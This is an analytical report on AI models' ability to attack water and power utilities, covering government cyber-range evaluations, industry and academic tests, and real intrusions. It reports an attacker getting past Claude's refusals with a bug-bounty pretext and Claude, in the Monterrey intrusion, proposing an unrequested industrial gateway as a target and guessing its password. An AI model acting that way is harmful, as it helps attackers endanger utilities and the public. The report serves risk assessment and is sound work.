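AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", an office network of about 20 machines with no industrial equipment. The agent starts without login details and must steal some, move between machines and reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI divides this attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

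AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That many tokens cost roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's earlier models. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, so a failure means only that the model did not finish within that budget, and an attacker who spent more might get further.

According to AISI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

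The average helps track progress because it can rise before any model completes an attack. It is a poor measure of an agent's ability to sabotage a utility, though, since the agent could complete most of an attack without affecting the pumps.

Even a fairly reliable agent can fail a long attack. If it has a 90% chance of completing each step and one failure ends the attempt, it will finish a 7-step attack about 48% of the time and a 32-step attack about 3% of the time. Yet the models completed the 32-step office range before the 7-step Cooling Tower, so the steps in Cooling Tower were probably harder.

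### The results on "Cooling Tower"

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed Cooling Tower as well as the first version of Mythos Preview. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model, and published its results in May in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | The Last Ones (office network, 32 steps) | Cooling Tower (industrial control system, 7 steps) |
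|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in the first report, 3 of 10 in the May post | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI pointed out that a model's abilities can change notably between checkpoints, without a new model release. A developer that tested an early checkpoint and assumed the later one was much the same could have missed the change in performance on Cooling Tower.

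AISI does not appear to have published a Cooling Tower result for a newer model since May. In July it reported on two open-weight models. The stronger, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges. GLM-5.2 therefore probably could not have completed Cooling Tower.

AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, an open-weight model might match the May result between September and December 2026. But AISI cautioned that the estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

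### Failing before the control system

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed Cooling Tower in the IT part of the attack, before reaching the control system. Their failures therefore provide almost no evidence about how well they would carry out the industrial steps. AISI warned against concluding from Mythos Preview's failure that AI models are bad at industrial sabotage.

Assante and Lee thought the second stage of an attack, the engineering, was harder than the IT steps that come first. The April results don't contradict this, because the models failed during the IT steps and never got to try the engineering.

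The failures also offer little reassurance to a utility whose controllers are reachable from the internet. The people who attacked Minnesota's water systems in July did not need to get through an office network. A model that fails to get through one might still help attack an exposed pump controller. A human attacker could also do the IT steps and then hand over to the model.

The May result is more informative about industrial skill. An agent's overall success rate on the range is its chance of reaching the control system multiplied by its chance of finishing the attack once there. Neither chance can be more than 100%, so if the newer checkpoint's true success rate was 30%, both chances must have been at least 30%.

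The second figure could be much higher. If all seven failures happened in the IT part, the model finished the industrial part every time it got there. If all ten attempts reached the control system, it finished three out of ten. The difference matters to a utility, because in the first case any improvement in hacking office networks would directly increase successful industrial attacks.

AISI could find out by starting some attempts inside the control network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* says AISI plans a similar approach for a newer office range, testing agents from both outside and inside the network.

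An AI agent that completed every industrial step on the range might still fail at a real plant. The range's designers built in a chain of flaws that leads to the goal. Nobody has laid out such a chain at a real plant, where a relay or an operator may also stop the attack. Tests on physical controllers, such as one described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), can check some of what a simulation may leave out.

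### What three successes in ten can establish

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. For three successes in ten, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten attempts about one time in forty, and an agent with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

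The newer checkpoint's six successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones give an interval of about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap so much that the May test can't show which range was harder for that model. The increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones isn't conclusive by itself either. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The evidence that models are improving comes from AISI's results across many models and tasks.

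An agent with a 10% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. A finding that no model has completed a simulated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, particularly when an attacker can make more attempts than the testers did.

If the true rate is 7%, the bottom of the interval, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have about a 77% chance of at least one success. Testers on a range can start each attempt afresh, but at a real utility a failed attempt may alert the staff, who can then disconnect the equipment, making later attempts less likely to work. Attacking 20 different utilities avoids some of this problem, and the July campaign showed that an attacker can reach far more than 20.

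The interval reflects only chance variation between attempts on the same range. It doesn't measure how often the model would succeed against a plant with different equipment and a different layout. A thousand more attempts on Cooling Tower would narrow the interval, but AISI would need to build more industrial ranges to estimate the success rate against other plants.

### Networks without defenders

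AISI describes the networks in both ranges as small and undefended. Nobody watches for intruders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. Staff at a utility can step in, as workers in Braham did when they restored the water within a couple of hours. An agent that completed a range might not have caused even that long an outage against the same workers.

On the other hand, an undefended network is similar to the networks at many small waterworks, where default passwords remain a problem. Cooling Tower may therefore be a fair guide to the chances of breaking into such a utility, though it would be less useful for judging an attack on a large power company with its own security team.

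In June tests reported in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, agents exploited real flaws in web software and modified their attack code to get past protection on individual machines. But they missed hidden ways in, struggled with long sequences of steps after a break-in, and left warning signals when the network had defences. Their results also varied a lot between attempts. A utility that monitors its network would have had some chance of catching those agents, though newer models may leave fewer signals.

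*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders. RAND saw one model build on the progress a different model had made in an earlier attack, which saved it time and money. If a water company gets its pumps working after an attack but doesn't find everything the intruder changed, the next attacker might not have to start from the beginning.

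### Newer models on a harder office network

AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by AISI on December 1, 2026, reports that two OpenAI models solved the hardest one. Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional research company unrelated to the power industry, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in.

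GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 74% to 100%, so luck is a poor explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

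GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The agents formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen these behaviors on its earlier ranges.

A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the agents reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the network's edge, although the agents still had no login details. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to an attack.

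Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised AISI on the range, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

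For utilities, the result suggests the obstacle that stopped the earlier models on Cooling Tower may be disappearing. A model that can break into a well-protected office network should get stuck less often on the IT steps of an industrial attack. The outcome would then depend more on the engineering, which Zero Energy did not test.

### The simulated water plant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, runs a more detailed simulation of a water treatment plant for CISA. It represents both the plant's computers and the physical process. In summer 2025, PNNL researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate attacks on the simulated plant, aiming to find weaknesses and improve its defences.

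PNNL's ALOHA software turns a researcher's plain-language request into a chain of attack steps and gives the AI model ready-made tools for acting on the network. According to PNNL (2026), ALOHA automates almost the whole process with human guidance and fixes its own errors. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that when a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed in one attempt, Claude found and used another known method.

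The laboratory estimated that reconstructing the attack took three hours instead of several weeks, but accounts differ on what was done in that time. Anthropic describes the task as reconstructing the attack, PNNL as defending against an attack of more than 100 steps, and AFCEA, a defence technology association, as completing attack sequences of that length.

PNNL's three-hour figure can't be compared directly with AISI's results, because AISI counted how often its agents reached a goal alone, while PNNL's researchers guided the model and gave it specialised tools. The figure is therefore better evidence of how a model can help experts than of what it can do by itself. The time saved is also the laboratory's own estimate, not a measured comparison with a team doing the same job without AI. Anthropic's account gives no success rate.

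Recreating an attack also takes less invention than planning a new one. AFCEA describes the tool ALOHA working from a leaked manual by the Conti ransomware gang. Turning the manual's 30 or 40 pages into working attack steps once took a person 20 to 30 days, and ALOHA took about an hour. An attacker with a good description of an earlier attack could save similar time, but someone would still have to work out how to damage a plant that nobody had attacked before.

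The simulation included a physical process, which makes it more relevant to sabotage than a simulated office network. But Anthropic's account doesn't describe any effect on the simulated water, such as a wrong chemical dose or a loss of pressure. The one step it describes in detail took place on a Windows computer. Claude Sonnet 4 was much less capable than the models AISI tested in 2026, so a newer model might need less guidance and fewer ready-made tools.

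## Tests of attack planning and of exploits on industrial controllers

Some researchers test one part of an attack at a time, which can show where a model helps more clearly than a complete simulated attack can. In a widely reported test of planning, three AI models produced workable attack plans in about 90% of attempts. In a test on a real industrial controller, a model needed a lot of expert help to write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) and later ruined the device. These tests don't show how much uplift a model provides, because none compared people with AI to people without it.

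### The Frenos planning test

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published test results for ten AI models, which it did not name. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, six were frontier models, two were American open-weight models and two were foreign ones. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides Frenos's count of 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

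For each plan, the researchers told the model about the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal, and the model had to arrange the actions into a sequence. A plan counted as a success if it would have reached the goal in Frenos's simulator. There were far fewer simulated runs than plans, so Frenos may not have run every plan in full.

| Models | Successful planning attempts |
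|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Planning from a supplied list is much easier than planning a real attack. In Assante and Lee's terms, the researchers had already done most of the first stage, in which an attacker breaks in and learns about the plant. They had also worked out which actions were possible, which a real attacker would have to do alone and might get wrong.

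Some of the plans left out necessary steps or assumed access rights that the attacker did not have. Someone who knows industrial systems could catch such mistakes, but a novice probably could not, so faulty plans are most useful to experts, who need the least help.

Frenos also distinguished between coverage, the share of attack routes for which a model succeeded at least once, and consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. Suppose a model finds a valid plan for every route, but in only one of three attempts. An expert who can recognise the valid plan could use the model for every route, while a novice choosing at random would pick a faulty plan two times out of three. The best open-weight model could therefore be more useful to an expert than its score of 36.2% suggests.

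Press accounts agree on the scores but not on which models received them. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) and NTV's *Yapay zekanın karanlık yüzü* (2026) attribute scores of 17.9% to 31.9% to three models that the researchers considered among the most advanced in general ability. That could suggest that less advanced models did better. Key4biz counts both these three models and the 90% group among the six frontier models, which fits the total of ten more easily.

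Even in Key4biz's account, frontier status was a poor predictor of planning skill. Frontier models scored from 17.9% to 92.9%, and one open-weight model beat three of them. Some of the low scores could reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill, but neither Key4biz nor Yeni Şafak reports how Frenos counted refusals. Yeni Şafak links the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in safeguards. This is odd because weaker safeguards should make it easier to get a plan from a model.

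Infobae also reports that it is only a matter of time before freely available models make such attacks easier, but Key4biz points out that the study doesn't establish that open-weight models will match the best frontier models, or when. A single round of tests can't show how quickly models are improving. Frenos described its set-up as relatively simple, and better tools might raise the scores, but it didn't measure their effect.

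Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject, since utilities that worry about AI-planned attacks are its natural customers. In a funding announcement, it described its business as AI-powered simulated attack testing for operational technology (OT) and said it had raised $6.4 million in total. It also claims that its annual recurring revenue has grown more than tenfold since the start of 2025, according to IT Brief UK. The results may still be right, but outsiders can't repeat the test without knowing which models Frenos used.

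In spring 2026, GAO investigators posing as ordinary users got two of four chatbots to plan physical attacks on the electrical grid, though the plans had some flaws, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

### Academic tests on water and power equipment

University researchers have published more detail about their methods. *AttackLLM* (Ahmed, 2025) used two older models, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek-V3, to invent attacks on a small working water treatment plant at a university in Singapore. The models used sensor records and design documents to infer rules that hold when the plant works normally. For example, the level in a tank has to match the flow in and out. The models then devised attacks that would break these rules.

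The models produced 159 attacks, and Ahmed judged 120 of them valid. Human experts had designed 36 attacks for the same plant. He concluded that the models had surpassed the experts in quality and quantity.

The numbers support only the claim about quantity. The experts had operated the plant for five days to produce their attacks, while Ahmed checked the models' attacks against existing data and designs without running them. Such data are least helpful for the most dangerous conditions, which a plant rarely enters. One model-generated rule about what should happen when a tank runs very low failed the check only because the data contained no such case.

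In the first of the plant's six treatment stages, the models reproduced nine of the ten human attacks and added 20 new ones. The human attacks dated from 2017 and came with a public dataset, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

*GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models' attack plans on real industrial controllers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The controllers represented a solar, a wind and a battery plant, and were connected to a commercial SCADA system. A program picked an unsafe condition at random, and a model planned how to cause it by altering readings or commands as they crossed the network. Software the researchers had written then carried out the plan.

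The dataset covers about 24 hours and contains 436 attacks from four models. In 212 of the attacks, more than one attacking program worked together. The models could have used up to five programs at once but almost always used one or two, so the test shows little about whether they could coordinate an attack on a whole region.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rates, 77.9% in one session and 84.8% in another. MiniMax M2.5 reached 53.4%, GPT-5.3-Codex 38.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%.

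Kellerer and Hagenmeyer scored each attack by having another AI model compare sensor data from before and during it. They counted the attack as a success if the model detected signs of tampering in at least one signal. An attack could therefore succeed without causing the unsafe condition, so these figures do not measure the share of attacks that put a plant in danger. A very subtle attack might also have gone undetected and counted as a failure.

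The study compares the four models only with each other. A simple script that changed signals at random might also have scored well by this standard, and running one would have been an easy way to find out how much the models' reasoning contributed.

Kellerer and Hagenmeyer write that such models enable even attackers without expert knowledge. Their test doesn't establish this, because they gave the model the layout of the network, the signals its devices exchange and a list of unsafe conditions. They also assumed that the attacker had already got into a remote plant in person. As a next step, they propose having an agent explore the network and collect the information they had given the model.

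The researchers also ran two network monitors, which detected about a third of the attacker's connections on average. Each monitor caught between four and eight of the 15 to 27 attacker connections in every session, so an operator who followed up a single alert might have found the intruder. However, these monitors raise many false alarms during maintenance, and a small waterworks may have no monitor or nobody to check its alerts.

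### Adapting an exploit to another controller

In 2026, the security company Forescout tested whether Anthropic's Claude could adapt an exploit for one type of PLC to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer. Forescout's researchers had written the original exploit, which let them run their own code on the first PLC. They gave Claude that exploit, a copy of the second PLC's built-in software, and the second PLC itself to experiment on.

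The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, which spent a lot of time on false leads and found a way to crash the controller but not to take control of it. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and pointed it to the relevant part of the software, and a researcher worked through the difficult sections with it until the exploit ran. Daniel dos Santos, head of research at Forescout's laboratory, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had needed the researcher's help to focus on "what to exploit and how".

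According to Forescout's own report, the final stage alone took eight hours, spread over several days, and cost more than $500 in model fees. The whole project therefore took longer and cost more, although Cybersecurity Dive gives eight hours as the total.

Once the exploit worked, Claude took 12 minutes to write two harmless programs that proved it could run code on the controller. The researchers then asked for something more ambitious, and one of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the device.

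Claude Opus 4.6 had done better on ordinary software. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, it was one of only two models to complete the more complex exploit task in an earlier Forescout benchmark. The models in that benchmark could read the software's source code, whereas Forescout had no source code for the controller and could not look inside it while it ran.

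Claude may not have given anyone much uplift on this task. Forescout accepts that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, while keeping the controller working. A novice could not have given Claude the help it needed. Forescout is concerned that models will need less help in future and could then adapt exploits to many kinds of controller at once.

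Attackers often don't need an exploit like this, as the July 2026 attacks on American water systems showed. An exploit matters more for a severe attack because it can give finer control of a device. Forescout showed in earlier research that such control could extend to safety functions, though only with a lot of expertise and effort.

The ruined controller also shows that an attacker's model could permanently damage a device by accident, and the utility would then have to replace it.

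### A factory testbed

Booz Allen, an American consulting company and government contractor, gave models much less information than Frenos or the Karlsruhe researchers did. According to Help Net Security, it built an isolated testbed that resembled a factory, with hundreds of devices and real controllers, and told the models only which ranges of network addresses were in scope. The models achieved all eight goals the company set. They mapped the network, got into the systems that run production and moved a robotic arm. One run went from the edge of the network into the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

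This answers part of the objection to the planning tests, because the models identified what was on the network themselves. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, which an intruder could also use at many small utilities. But moving a robotic arm requires much less knowledge of a physical process than making a town's water unsafe. Commands also failed at times. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting. The models often found another way, though a person had to approve each physical action.

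Help Net Security writes that a single run combined work that used to require several specialists and days of effort. If that is right, the models could greatly speed up an attack by experts. Booz Allen would have to test specialists without AI on the same testbed to measure the speedup. Help Net Security also doesn't report how many attempts the models needed for each goal.

### What a controlled trial would need

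To measure uplift, researchers have to assign people at random to work with or without AI and give both groups the same task. Of these tests, Ahmed's comes closest, but it compares models' output with that of human experts, so it doesn't show how much better an expert or a novice would do with a model's help. Real intrusions can't be used to measure uplift either. Even when investigators recover evidence that an attacker used AI, as in the case described in Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, they can't observe what the same attacker would have done without it.

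No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps people attack power or water utilities. The closest is a trial of general hacking skills that Britain's AISI commissioned from RAND (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The researchers gave 157 people a series of cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI.

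AI made little measurable difference to how many participants completed a whole attack, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them more with starting than with finishing.

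Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean AI had no effect. In an invented example, 8 of 40 novices succeed without AI and 15 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate nearly doubles, yet chance alone would produce a gap that big roughly one time in ten. The models were also older than those in the Karlsruhe and Forescout tests, and half of the participants with AI had requests refused. A newer model without safeguards might have helped them more.

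A trial for utilities would need more people if few participants succeeded. If 5% succeeded without AI and 15% succeeded with it, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is almost twice as many in total as RAND had. Researchers could get more information from a smaller trial by scoring each stage separately and starting some participants inside the control network.

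The group without AI should have search engines, public manuals and ordinary hacking tools, because real attackers already have these. Participants should include hackers who know little about industrial processes and engineers who know little about hacking, because each lacks different skills that a model could supply. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues in its title that attackers are held back by a lack of know-how. If so, a trial that tested only computer skills could miss the most important kind of uplift.

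The participants would also need a realistic plant to attack, either an isolated testbed or a detailed simulation, with working protective equipment and operators who respond. Researchers could then judge each attack by how far the process moved outside safe limits and how long the operators took to restore it, rather than by how convincing the plan looked. Anyone judging the results should not know which participants had used AI.

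Testing the same model with and without its safeguards would show whether it fails a task because it lacks the ability or because the safeguards block it. The results without safeguards are especially relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

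## AI use found in real intrusions

In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and had Anthropic's Claude explore it. Claude found a login page that might have led to the plant's control systems, tried to guess the password and failed. This is the best-documented use of AI against a water or power utility, because investigators recovered much of what the model wrote.

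### The intrusion at Monterrey

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered a hacking campaign against Mexican government bodies while testing new ways to watch hackers online, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). It found long, publicly accessible conversations with Claude from the campaign, which began in December 2025. Gambit said the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, and that Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks.

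Some of the alleged victims disputed this. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied one, and SC Media reported that the tax authority had also dismissed the claim. The Monterrey utility did not immediately comment, so most of what is publicly known about the intrusion there comes from the files Gambit recovered.

Gambit asked Dragos to help study the attack on the utility. Dragos analysed over 350 files and other traces, mostly AI-written attack scripts. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced reports in Spanish. Claude wrote all of the main tool, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for jobs such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. A separate program for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a professional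 one in two days.

The attacker told Claude to gather information across the utility's office network. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between plant equipment and office computers and has a web page for monitoring and control. The attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology (OT), according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude still identified the gateway, rated it valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target.

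The web page was protected by a single password. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guessing. Every attempt failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the control network or seen anything inside it. In Assante and Lee's terms, the attack ended in the first stage, so it doesn't show how well Claude would have handled the engineering in the second.

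Accounts differ on how much of this the attacker decided. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, a download page for the company's full report, describes Claude as starting to develop a way in without any prompting about industrial systems. Help Net Security writes that the attacker instructed Claude to attack the gateway. Gambit, as quoted by Thomson Reuters, called the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation". These accounts are compatible if Claude proposed the target and the attacker approved it. A human ran the campaign, but the idea of attacking the plant seems to have come from Claude.

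### No new capability, but a new target

Dragos concluded that current models provide no new capability against industrial systems, since Claude relied on publicly documented techniques. But it also concluded that models make operational technology more visible to attackers already inside an office network. This attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, yet Claude identified a route towards one within hours of the office network breach.

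Both can be true because the first is about what an attacker can do and the second is about how many attackers will try. Dragos points out that far more intruders understand office networks than industrial ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 intruders a year get into utilities' office networks, that 1% of them notice a gateway to the plant and try it, and that 2% of those who try get through. On average, one intruder would get through every five years. If models led half of the intruders to try the gateway, about ten would get through each year, even though each attempt would be no more likely to work than before.

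The real increase could be much smaller, because many intruders have no reason to disrupt a water plant. Someone who steals data to sell gains nothing from stopping a pump, although an extortionist might threaten to. The Monterrey attacker gave up after two rounds of guessing.

Recognising the gateway may not have required much knowledge either, since looking up the product's name would probably have revealed its purpose. But an office network contains many servers, and an attacker looking for personal data has little reason to investigate the gateway. Part of Claude's contribution was that it could examine everything it found, even when the work was tedious.

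WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, similarly describes AI-enabled attacks as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but already making common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit. The Monterrey utility had avoided one of the most common weaknesses, a default password on the gateway. If it had left one in place, the same model using the same methods might have gained access.

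### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. According to Claims Journal, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, which pays people to report security flaws. Claude objected when the attacker wanted to delete logs, because honest testers don't need to hide what they do. The attacker then changed approach and got past the safeguards. Anthropic's representative said Claude still refused some requests during the campaign, and that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 included probes that can disrupt misuse.

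OpenAI gave two different accounts. In February it said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. In a later statement to Infosecurity Magazine, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, it said it knew that someone had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems. It called such analysis "inherently dual use", because legitimate security teams need it too, and said that other companies' models had carried out the attack itself.

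Gambit described a larger role for OpenAI's models, saying the attacker had asked ChatGPT for advice on moving through networks, choosing login details and judging the risk of detection. OpenAI's February statement could still be accurate if ChatGPT refused some requests and GPT-4.1 accepted others. The summarising may also have mattered more than it sounds, since an attacker with 150 gigabytes of stolen files needs a way to find the useful ones.

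This practice continued after accounts were banned. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that reports on the Mexican case and on activity from June 2026 both describe attackers using several language models to solve problems during their campaigns.

AI played a much smaller part in an earlier case, which OpenAI reported in October 2024. Accounts that OpenAI linked to CyberAv3ngers, the group that claimed the Aliquippa attack, had used ChatGPT to ask about industrial equipment and default passwords and to get help debugging scripts. OpenAI concluded that this gave the group only limited help, which it could have got from public tools without AI. OpenAI had an interest in playing down the danger, but its conclusion is plausible because manuals often list default passwords. By 2026, a model could run commands as well as answer questions about them, which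 was a larger change.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

On August 19, 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes the activity as reconnaissance and capability development. The attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed PLCs, got into some that had default or minimal protection, and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change data on the controllers. Energy and water were among the most targeted sectors, and the targeted models included safety controllers.

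In the main text of their advisory, the agencies did not name the attackers, describe any outage or damage, or give figures for the scale of the activity. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* went further, with a headline about hackers hitting American infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale". The agencies did not connect the activity to the attacks in Minnesota three weeks earlier.

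Scanning for industrial devices is common. According to Help Net Security, between September and November 2025 the network security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from such devices, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses. Attempts to change data came from only one machine. If that pattern is typical, the most worrying part of the Siemens advisory is its report that attackers were changing data as well as reading it.

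The agencies "assess" that the activity was likely meant to prepare for disrupting critical infrastructure, but this is an inference about the attackers' intentions. They are less definite in their list of techniques, where they suggest that the attackers may have changed data for reconnaissance, to test their abilities or to prepare for a later attack. Testing a tool and preparing sabotage could leave much the same traces on a controller.

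The agencies were more confident about AI's contribution, writing that it was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools. But they did not explain in the main text how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or compare the work with what the same attackers could have done without it. They may have evidence they can't publish, such as intelligence on the attackers or records from an AI company. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell how much time AI saved.

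Some of the published details suggest that AI may have added little. The scripts used public information about known flaws and an existing open-source library that handles communication with these controllers. A competent programmer could probably have written something similar without AI. A model would save the programmer time and might let someone who can't program write the scripts. It could do either without information about what the controller was running.

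Other attackers have managed without such scripts. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has used the manufacturers' own software to connect to exposed controllers at American water and energy sites. Help Net Security reports that the group copied files from the devices and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Falsifying readings is one of the harder steps in Assante and Lee's account of sabotage, and Help Net Security does not mention the group using AI to do it.

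### Whether knowledge of the process is still the barrier

The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026. Its researchers described many modern attempts to tamper with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to Help Net Security.

Several groups in the review seem to have used AI to write malware. HeartlessSoul used AI-generated programs to install a remote-control tool it had also built with AI. GOFFEE attacked Russian defence companies with components that resembled a language model's output. The security company Check Point thought Nimbus Manticore had probably used AI to develop a backdoor, a hidden way back into a compromised computer. These tools help attackers get into computers and stay there, but Help Net Security does not describe any of them as operating industrial equipment.

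It draws on the review to argue that attackers are mainly held back by a lack of knowledge about the physical process. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but learning which command will destroy the machinery can take years of work in an industry. Its best example is an attack on an Israeli food producer, where an intruder changed a refrigeration system's valve settings. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Profero, which handled the response, attributed the campaign to a persona directed by the Iranian state.

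ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water and desalination plants, was apparently meant to raise chlorine levels, but the security company Darktrace found that a programming error made it delete itself before it did anything. Darktrace thought the malware could have caused real damage if activated. Wylie disagreed in *ZionSiphon*, an analysis for Dragos, and judged that it was written with malicious intent but had no industrial capability. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* suggests the malware was a mock-up or a non-functional demonstration.

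CyberScoop reported that ZionSiphon's developers appeared to have used AI. If so, the AI did not make up for their ignorance of how water plants work. This somewhat supports the process-knowledge argument, though a better model or better prompts might have helped them more.

In the Monterrey intrusion, Claude recognised an industrial gateway and explained why it mattered. Help Net Security argues that this shows the gap beginning to close, but that goes too far, because knowing that a server connects to a plant is mostly knowledge about computer networks. To poison the water, an attacker would have to know how much of a chemical the plant can add, which alarms will sound and how long the staff will take to respond. Nothing published about the intrusion shows Claude working on such questions.

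The food plant case is also imperfect evidence. Help Net Security infers from the damage that the intruder understood refrigeration, but someone trying valves at random could also occasionally destroy something. For example, Claude permanently disabled Forescout's test controller without anyone intending it.

Models could eventually supply much of the missing knowledge. Some of it is general engineering, which models can learn from textbooks. The rest is specific to a particular plant, and an intruder can steal it from the utility's office computers and give it to a model. SOCRadar, another security company, lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bid records among the data reportedly exposed at the Monterrey utility. Such records can show what equipment a utility has bought. In Ahmed's study, models devised attacks from a water plant's design documents and sensor data, but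 nobody ran them.

Kaspersky also expects industrial companies to give away this knowledge themselves by asking public models to solve their control problems. For attackers to benefit, developers would have to train new models on those conversations, and the models would have to repeat useful details from them. Help Net Security's account gives no evidence that either has happened.

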